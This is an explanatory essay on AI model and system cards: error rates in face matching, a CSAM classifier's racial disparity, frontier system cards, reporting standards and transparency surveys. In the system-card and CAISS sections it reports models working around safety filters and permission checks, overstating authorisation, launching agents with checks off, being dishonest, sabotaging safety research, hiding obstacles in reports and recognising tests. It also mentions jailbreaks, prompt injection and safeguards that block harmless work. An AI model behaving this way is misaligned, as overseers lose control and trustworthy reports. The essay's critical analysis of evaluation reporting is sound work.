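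The simplest way to report uncertainty is to print the counts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does this for the image generator's filters. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, had an automated grader identify the images that did, and counted how many of those the filters caught. In standard mode, they caught 658 of 685, or 96.1%. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and uses tools before it produces an image, they caught 406 of 464, or 87.5%.

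These counts give 95% intervals of roughly 94% to 97% and 84% to 90%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The second interval is probably a little too narrow because it is based partly on repeated attempts at the same prompts, which tend to have similar results. OpenAI reran the prompts to collect more bad images because thinking mode produced so few at first.

The same card also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. When every image in the test is counted, 99.1% of attempts in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode had a safe outcome. The two modes score almost the same because thinking mode produced far fewer bad images, although the filters missed one in eight of those. OpenAI reports both measures, so a customer can see that safety in thinking mode depends less on the filters and more on the model.

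### Rekognition's figures, worked through

AWS reports that in iBeta's test of Rekognition face matching, the lowest true match rate in any of the six groups was 99.97185% at a threshold of 95, and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accredits iBeta. Testing by an outside lab makes the card's results more credible, since independent tests have sometimes contradicted vendors' own figures.

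A true match rate of 99.97185% means the service fails to match 0.02815% of same-person pairs, so a bank would turn away about 282 of every million genuine logins. A true non-match rate of 99.99988% means the service wrongly matches 0.00012% of different-person pairs, or 1.2 per million comparisons. Both error rates are very low for a login that compares one selfie with one stored photograph.

Searching a collection is much harder than comparing two faces, because the service compares the new face with every face stored there. At a false match rate of 0.0000012 per comparison, a customer who searches a million faces for someone who isn't among them will get an average of 1,000,000 × 0.0000012 = 1.2 false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0000012)^1,000,000, or about 70%.

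| Faces in the collection | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 10,000,000 | 12 | Over 99.9% |

A customer who makes 1,000 searches of the million-face collection should expect about 1,200 false matches. If the person searched for is in the collection in 100 of those searches, the service will also return about 100 correct matches. Only about one match in 13 would then be correct, even though the service correctly rejects 99.99988% of pairs of different people.

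These calculations are rough, partly because the 70% assumes that false matches occur independently. The expected number of false matches does not rely on that assumption. False matches probably cluster around people with common features, so some searches would return several and more than calculated would return none. The estimate is also too pessimistic because it applies the lowest of the six rates to everyone. But that rate was measured on sharp, well-lit photographs, so the estimate is probably too optimistic for a customer with worse ones, and this could be the larger error.

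AWS leaves out the separate results for each group, the sample sizes, and the confidence intervals. A true non-match rate of 99.99988% could come from one false match in about 833,000 comparisons or from 12 in 10 million.

A test with one error in 833,000 independent comparisons would give a 95% interval for the false match rate of about 0.03 to 6.7 per million. A test with 12 errors in 10 million would give about 0.6 to 2.1 per million. For the search of a million faces, the chance of a false match could therefore be from 3% to almost 100% in the first case, and from 46% to 88% in the second. The card's five decimal places suggest much more precision than a reader can confirm.

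The true match rate has the same problem. A single failure in 3,552 same-person pairs would give exactly 99.97185%.

There are also no figures for a threshold of 80, which AWS gives as an example for films and family photographs. Lowering the threshold to 80 should not reduce the true match rate or raise the true non-match rate, but a customer cannot tell how much either would change. A few extra false matches may not matter in a holiday album, but they would matter more to a broadcaster that uses the service to name people in news footage.

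AWS also doesn't explain how iBeta chose the different-person pairs. A young woman and an old man are usually easier to tell apart than two young women, so a test with many mixed pairs would produce a better rate. A six-row table could give the number of people, pairs and errors for each group at both thresholds, and one sentence could describe how iBeta formed the pairs.

### A classifier for rare images

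On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, on the Deployment Safety Hub where it also publishes its system cards. The card has separate sections on demographic performance, tests by early partners, known limitations and what precision means in live use. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

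Online platforms find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of previously identified images. This method cannot detect new images, so platforms also use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US hotline for reports of such material and gave the company controlled access to data from past cases.

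The detection rates in the card differ sharply by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

A small sample probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Even if the test had included only 31 images tagged as Black and the classifier had caught 19, the 95% interval would be about 44% to 76%, still below the lowest rate for any other group. The cause is harder to determine. ROOST reports that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, so age could account for part of the difference if the images tagged as Black included more very young children. Results broken down by both age and race would help settle this.

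Rodriguez and four colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card paper, welcomed the card in their article because safety teams need such figures to set thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. Developers can also use the figures to see what to improve, and the figures could eventually help the field agree on standard metrics. Since other developers of these classifiers publish no cards, nobody can tell whether their products treat Black children better. Rodriguez and colleagues credited OpenAI with making the disparity visible and said it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

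Some of this praise comes from people with a stake in the card's success. ROOST makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing and reporting harmful content, and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to it. Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the article. Still, the article presents the worst figure prominently and without excuses.

The card is also evidence that a company will sometimes voluntarily publish a poor result. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an earlier article by Mitchell, François and others, explains why this had not happened before in child safety. Developers of general-purpose models are under pressure to disclose results because they compete for users who want to compare products. A few suppliers dominate child safety technology, so they face little of that pressure. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism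 and legal liability. OpenAI offers its classifier free to approved organisations, so it has no sales of it to lose, which may have made disclosure easier.

The rarity of abuse images creates a separate difficulty. Imagine a classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images. If *r* is its recall, *f* its false positive rate and *p* the share of images that show abuse, then:

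precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this formula to a million uploads.

| Abuse images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A developer that tested it on a set in which half the images showed abuse could report a precision of 99.9%, while a platform with 100 abuse images per million uploads would find that 11 of every 12 flags were wrong. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. A card for any service that looks for something rare should do the same and state how common the target was in the test set.

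Recall, by contrast, is hard to measure in live use. Reviewers normally see only the images that the classifier flags, so they don't know how many abuse images it missed. They could check a random sample of the rest, but at 100 abuse images per million, 10,000 uploads would contain only one on average. A developer therefore needs a test set with many known abuse images to measure recall, and real traffic to measure precision.

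OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abuse images, and that its flags were about twice as likely to be right. Both figures describe the same improvement, because cutting the total number of flags to 52% while keeping the same number of correct ones multiplies the share that are correct by 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. That share could have risen from 5% to about 10% or from 45% to about 87%, so a platform could not use the comparison alone to decide how many reviewers to hire.

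Three early partners reported results that can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is precision for the highest scores only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company might choose not to ban someone over a correct flag. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one kind of image.

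A platform that wants to use the classifier should run it on a sample of its own uploads, with trained staff reviewing the flags, before it chooses a threshold. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to rely on public test data, but possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, which makes it much harder for outsiders to repeat OpenAI's own test. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks instead, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

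## Documenting general-purpose models and agents

The original model card template fits general-purpose models poorly because it assumes that the writer can list a model's uses, the factors that affect its performance and its possible errors. OpenAI's abuse-image classifier does one job, so the company could decide in advance which images to test, which groups to compare and which mistakes to count. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, fix programs and answer medical questions for people whose plans the developer doesn't know.

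"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) lists a few suitable uses for a smile detector and some unsuitable ones. A language model has too many suitable uses to list, so developers tend to list prohibited uses instead. Anthropic does this in a separate usage policy, which also sets requirements for high-risk uses.

Testing 50 uses in 20 languages at four settings would produce 4,000 results before the tester divided any of them by age, gender or skin type. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that output quality varies by language and reports results from two multilingual tests. A customer who wants to summarise Finnish insurance claims will still have to test that combination itself.

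A language model's errors are just as hard to list. A face-matching service can make two kinds of mistake, but a language model can invent a court case, refuse a harmless request or explain how to make a poison, and each needs its own test.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, can also do harm through their actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a product that could operate a web browser, run code and read files from a user's Google Drive. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it started further agents with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and judged that the model was trying to finish the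 user's task. Ten million outputs could still include almost 1,000 such cases.

### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The company has since released version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the contents of the September card are typical.

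Capability tests measure how well a model does useful work. They fill about 40 of the 200-odd pages in Anthropic's card and cover subjects including software engineering, mathematics, computer use and healthcare. Their results are the closest equivalent to those in an original model card, but Anthropic mostly breaks them down by task rather than by group of people. Its tests for bias and integrity, which include political even-handedness and elections, take up about seven pages.

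Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Anthropic sets two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

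OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that both models were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

Both companies also test their models' conduct, including whether they deceive users, ignore restrictions or evade monitoring. These tests are the largest part of Anthropic's card, at nearly 50 pages. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to make knowingly false statements if it judged the harm to be low. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

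A model that recognises a conduct test may behave better during it, a problem that tests of face matching don't have. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and that the two scored similarly on most of the conduct tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone can't show whether this is true, so evidence from monitoring real use, like Anthropic's, is especially valuable.

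The safeguards part of a card covers the filters, refusals and access limits around the model, and attempts to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past them. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 but acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless work. After finding that its new models resisted jailbreaks less well, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

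Developers draw on these results when deciding how to release a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. OpenAI released both GPT-6.2 models despite their Critical rating for cybersecurity, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In these cases, reaching a level led to more protection rather than a decision against release. A system card therefore mainly explains why the developer considered the model safe enough to offer, and gives customers less information about whether it suits a particular job.

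### Amazon's shorter answer

AWS kept its service card format for the Nova models, with the headings it had added for generative services. The card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro is still a guide to using the service rather than a long account of the decision to release the models, and AWS leaves more of the testing to customers.

This is a reasonable way to deal with an open-ended list of uses. Once an insurer decides to summarise claims with Nova, the system has a single use again. The insurer can collect 500 past claims, define what counts as an error and compare results across the languages its clients use.

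But customers can't do all the testing. An insurer can't find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and it will probably miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent disables a safety check once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.049). The provider has to run these tests and publish the results in the service card or a document it links to, such as Amazon's technical report on the Nova 2 family.

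### What a reader needs to know about a result

A score is of little use unless the reader knows which version of the model the developer tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but their scores on the Terminal-Bench coding test were 5.1 points apart, as the software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. These safeguards can also pass a request to a different, "fallback" model. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests did so against the fallback model.

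Anthropic states in each section of the card which configuration it tested, but it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" in the section on methods. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also corrected chart labels in three sections, which had said "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

The reader also needs to know which tools the model had and its effort setting, which controls how long it reasons before answering. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports from the June card that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on a hard coding test at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5% to 6% at every setting. Most of the card's headline scores used maximum effort, so a customer who chose low effort to save money could get a much weaker system than the card suggests. More effort doesn't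 always help. Anthropic had to correct the setting at which Fable 5 did best on another test, Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high".

Comparing a model with earlier ones shows whether something has got worse, but the result depends on which earlier model is used. In an automated audit of its conduct, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic reports both comparisons, but a less careful developer could have published only the favourable one. Comparisons with other companies' models need more caution, because Anthropic generally takes those figures from the companies themselves or from public leaderboards, and the test conditions may have been different.

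A card should also give the result that would have changed the developer's decision. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are sensible, but they would apply to any high score on that test, so such a test can help rule out a danger but cannot confirm one. A developer that knows this before running the test should say so then, and plan a better test in case the score is high.

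Finally, the reader needs to know who ran the test. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections on tests of the model's conduct run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research.

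In-house tests are sometimes hard for anyone else to repeat. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which measures how well a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Keeping them private makes it unlikely that the model saw the answers during training, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the score. The sample is also small. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 results correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 50% to 86%. OpenAI fairly calls the test exploratory, and the company could make a later version more credible by giving the data to an outside laboratory.

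All five pieces of information can fit in a few lines. An entry for an invented model might read:

> The final release of Model X completed 61 of 100 tasks in version 2 of the test, using a web browser, with safeguards on and effort set to high. Its predecessor completed 48 under the same conditions. The company would have restricted access to Model X if it had completed 80. An outside laboratory ran both tests.

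Readers can also use the counts to estimate how uncertain the improvement is. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the 13-point gain would run from about −1 to 27 points.

### Two proposals for standard reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors started from an earlier checklist by a co-author, Righetti, and added details they had often found missing from developers' reports. They then revised the checklist with advice from specialists in transparency, testing and weapons risks. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and none for the rest.

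Readers should look at the separate grades as well as the total. With ten criteria, a report that partly satisfied all of them would get five points, and so would one that fully satisfied five and ignored the rest. The second report might omit something essential, such as how the developer gave the model its instructions.

A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the comparison was a way to study ordinary practice and identify recommendations that might be difficult to follow.

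STREAM is meant to get developers to write better reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making existing results easier to interpret, because developers have often neglected to fill in extra forms. Its system automatically combines descriptions of benchmarks (standard tests) with a shared repository of results and catalogues of model details, and matches different names for the same model.

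The system traces each score to exactly what someone measured. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" turns out to mean accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Each result then gets four signals:

- whether it comes with the settings needed to repeat it
- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or someone else reported it
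- whether it is comparable with other results on the same test

Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Some settings may be missing only from the database, because a developer could have published them in a long report that nobody copied from. A customer looking up a score in the database still wouldn't find those settings without going back to the report.

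For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate might not hold for other benchmarks, since those that attract several testers may not be typical. The disagreement is still a good reason not to treat a developer's figure as precise when nobody else has reported one.

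### The CAISS review of Anthropic's card

In 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviewed Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how open the companies were and how much an outsider could verify. They did not test the models, so the review could show what the card omitted or played down, but not whether its figures were correct. Michael Riegler, who led the work, also co-wrote "Evaluation Cards".

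When CAISS published the review, outsiders had little besides the card to judge the two models by. A US export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone.

CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results even with access to the models. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or configurations the company did not offer to customers. Publishing the software would solve the problem of internal software. For tests that cost too much to repeat, a developer could publish the model's answers and let outsiders check the scoring.

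The review's most serious criticism concerned worsening safety results. In AISI's tests, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula describes this as actively working against attempts to evaluate the model. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also less effective against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. CAISS said that Anthropic had disclosed these regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

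Anthropic took a similar tone in its launch announcement, writing that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both this and AISI's finding can be true, because Anthropic's audit combined many kinds of behaviour while AISI looked at one. An average can hide a bad result for a single behaviour, just as it can for a single group of people. A summary should also give both rates behind the "seven times", because an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a different response from one from 10% to 70%.

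Anthropic's later cards put more of the bad news in their summaries. The summary of the September card for Mythos 5.1 mentions the slight regression in conduct and the model's lower honesty under pressure. The summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published the same month, reports that the model refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Someone who reads only these summaries will learn about some important weaknesses, whether or not the CAISS review influenced the change.

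CAISS found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and found that results outsiders could not reproduce were common across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and inflate the scores.

Even on contamination, though, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details it used to give. CAISS also criticised a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. A customer could not know whether a poor answer was due to the model or the safeguard, and an outsider who repeated a test might get a lower score because of the safeguard. This may be the safeguard on developing advanced language models. Anthropic changed that safeguard and its description in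 the card within two days of publication.

In its later report on AI in Norway, CAISS concluded that nobody should treat system cards as independent safety assurance. Simula's summary of that report advises organisations with high-risk uses to arrange independent testing in their own setting.

### Comparing one developer's card with another's

Even a careful reader will struggle to use system cards to choose between developers. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, written for the online newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and related material to see whether the most useful parts of each card would fit on a Pokémon-sized card. The collection came to about 476,000 words, or around 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute.

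The cards' inconsistent content was a bigger problem than their length. Developers reported anywhere from a handful of measured results to dozens, and some wrote mostly about capabilities while others concentrated on safety. Even when two cards included the same benchmark, the developers might have used different parts of it or run the model with different effort settings or surrounding software.

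A shared benchmark name can also be misleading. Anthropic's September card uses ExploitGym to measure how well Mythos 5.1 can attack software, so a high score would be a warning. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test that uses difficult ExploitGym problems to see whether the model will decline to exploit a honeypot, which is a weakness planted as bait. A high score on that test would be reassuring.

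Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the finished set of trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers. The trading card for GPT-6 Astra reduces a model card of about 28,000 words to a short description and a few scores, including 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. Readers can quickly see what a developer chose to report, but the scores they compare may come from tests run under different conditions. A score of 99.9 also leaves almost no room for a later model to show improvement.

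Campsie and colleagues recognise that developers often have good reasons to write new tests, since old ones become too easy or miss new risks. But replacing a test interrupts the comparison with earlier models. A developer can preserve some continuity by running both tests on at least two successive models before dropping the old one. If developers also agreed on a few shared tests with fixed tools and effort settings, customers could compare their models directly on those tests, and each company could still add its own.

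## Checking whether cards are published and complete

Checking whether a provider publishes complete cards takes patience but doesn't require access to the model. The checker lists what the provider has released, checks whether each release had a public card on its release date, and scores each card against a fixed set of questions. A journalist or a customer's purchasing department can do this as well as a laboratory can, but it won't show whether the numbers in a card are right.

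### Listing the releases and finding the cards

The list of services to check can't come from the provider's page of cards, because every service on that page has a card. Price lists, release notes and developer documentation are better sources. If a provider has too many services to check them all, the checker can draw a random sample. By the rule of three, even if all 30 services in a random sample have cards, about 10% of the provider's services could still lack one.

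The checker must also decide what counts as a card. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI published an addendum to an earlier system card, with updated basic safety results for the new versions. A checker can reasonably accept an addendum for the subjects it updates and rely on the original card for the rest, as long as the same rule applies to every provider.

A card's update date can be mistaken for its publication date. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) first appeared on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after the model. A later copy on Google's site gives only an update date, 9 May, so someone who found only that copy would think the card was about six weeks late. Google's current list of model cards also shows when the company last updated each one.

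Saving a copy on the day helps readers check dates and also spot later changes to the text. In the introduction to the April version, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May that sentence was no longer in the introduction. A reader without the April copy would not know to check whether Google had dropped the promise or moved it elsewhere.

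### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Nolan and Kahn reported in Fortune that this appeared to break promises Google made at the White House in July 2023, to the G7 countries that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). At the White House, Google and other companies agreed to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the best models of the time. Each report would cover safety tests, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

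Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card two weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". The pledges it quotes set no deadline, so Google may have met their literal terms. But developers had no card to consult for three weeks while they were deciding whether to build on the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the delay also drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

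Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It was six pages long, at least three times the length that Mitchell and colleagues recommended, but Bankston said it lacked key safety results, such as those from attempts to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. He suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results until the model left its preview stage.

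Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they come from, would have no published results of their own. Google's list for 2026 is somewhat reassuring because it has separate cards for variants such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio, though a separate card does not guarantee separate test results.

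OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a card for it. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which came out with a safety report that same week, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the level at which the company would withhold a model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level.

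In its explanation, OpenAI also treats a card as only a report on extreme dangers. A customer that wanted GPT-4.1 to summarise medical notes needed to know its limits and error rates whether or not a more powerful model existed.

Other companies also published late or short cards that year. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and Meta published no technical report to go with it.

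A checker should record the company's explanation beside each gap, because the explanations show where a promise is too vague. Google's and OpenAI's pledges left room for argument over deadlines, previews and which models count as "frontier". A provider could avoid all three arguments by promising to publish a card on the day of every public release, including previews.

### Scoring a card

A simple rubric, or set of marking rules, uses the nine parts of the original model card template. As in STREAM, each answer earns 1, ½ or 0, and an answer too vague to use counts as missing. AWS's 2024 card for Rekognition face matching might get these marks:

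| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | 1 | Names the service, the release and a way to send feedback |
| Intended use | 1 | Gives two groups of uses, unsupported images and the limit on police use |
| Factors | ½ | Lists sources of variation in images, but not which ones went untested |
| Metrics | ½ | Gives two success rates at one threshold, without uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | ½ | Describes one outside test set in general terms |
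| Training data | 0 | Mentions large, varied datasets, but no sources or mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | ½ | Gives the lowest rates among six groups, but not each group's rates |
| Ethical considerations | ½ | Discusses fairness and privacy, but describes governance only in general terms |
| Caveats and recommendations | ½ | Gives plenty of advice, but doesn't say which groups the test left out |

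The total is 5 out of 9. A marker who gave a point for every part the card mentions would award 9, and one who accepted only full answers would award 2. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore also publish the marking rules and the mark for each part.

The questions should also suit the reader's decision. A bank that plans to use face matching at login might reject any card without results for each group, however well it scores on everything else. Essential items like this work better as requirements than as points added to a total score.

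### What the early surveys found

The first large survey covered Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. That is 42.8%, although the paper also gives 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The share of models with cards is the better measure of how many developers follow the practice, while the share of downloads is a better guide to what users encounter. Together, the figures imply that models with cards averaged about 13 times as many downloads as models without them. Cards may attract users, but popular models may also have more careful authors. The researchers ran a separate experiment to investigate this.

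Many of the cards had little in them. The researchers used keywords to detect each section and compared all the cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to explain how they had trained a model than how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues found sentences about results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. They analyzed sentences, so they may have missed scores that appeared only in tables.

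The environmental sections show another limit of keyword searches. Of the 639 that the researchers found, 542 matched the standard text of two automated model-building tools. Those 542 sections gave readers information about emissions, but they aren't evidence that the developers had thought about the subject. They do suggest that having software fill in a section is the easiest way to get it completed.

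For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents and rated each on 22 questions based on the nine parts of the template. Fifty came from popular models on Hugging Face, and others came from places such as the code-sharing site GitHub. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had measured ethical problems or tried to reduce them. Many also gave little detail on how the developers had collected their data and what the test statistics meant.

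Bhat and colleagues chose mostly documents from developers who had adopted the idea of model cards, plus some others for comparison, so their results probably make ordinary practice look better than it was. They also studied whether a software tool could prompt people to write better cards.

In a newer and much larger count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a program to sort the information about each model into standard fields. On average, it filled 19.5% of the fields that correspond to a model card.

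These two studies can't show whether cards have improved or got worse since 2022, because they measured different things. Liang's team counted sections in cards, while the newer study counted fields that a program could extract, and included models with no card. The program found a meaningful description for only 211 models, probably more because of its own limits than because of what developers wrote.

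The newer study also shows that a completeness score can easily make documentation look better than it is. The overall score averaged 54 out of 100 and never fell below 46.6. Every model received full marks, worth 20 points before penalties, for required fields such as a serial number and a format version. Those fields describe the generated file and give customers no information about how the model behaves.

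### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed check of the large commercial developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model). Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and the model's use after release. The Index considers everything a company discloses, not only its cards.

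The companies averaged about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Much of the secrecy appears to be a choice, since IBM met all 34 indicators about building a model while Midjourney and Mistral met none.

The marking is strict, and a passage that a keyword search would count as a disclosure can still earn no point. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI described its training data as a mixture of public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, but received no point for how it had acquired the data.

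Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, compared with a little more than half if they had marked at random in similar proportions. They then sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and new information raised the average score by almost 10 points.

This step matters because searchers miss things. For the six companies that did not submit their own reports, the researchers and an AI agent searched for information separately. On average, the agent found something the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found something the agent had missed on eight. "No information found" is therefore weak evidence that a company has disclosed nothing, at least until someone has searched twice and asked the company.

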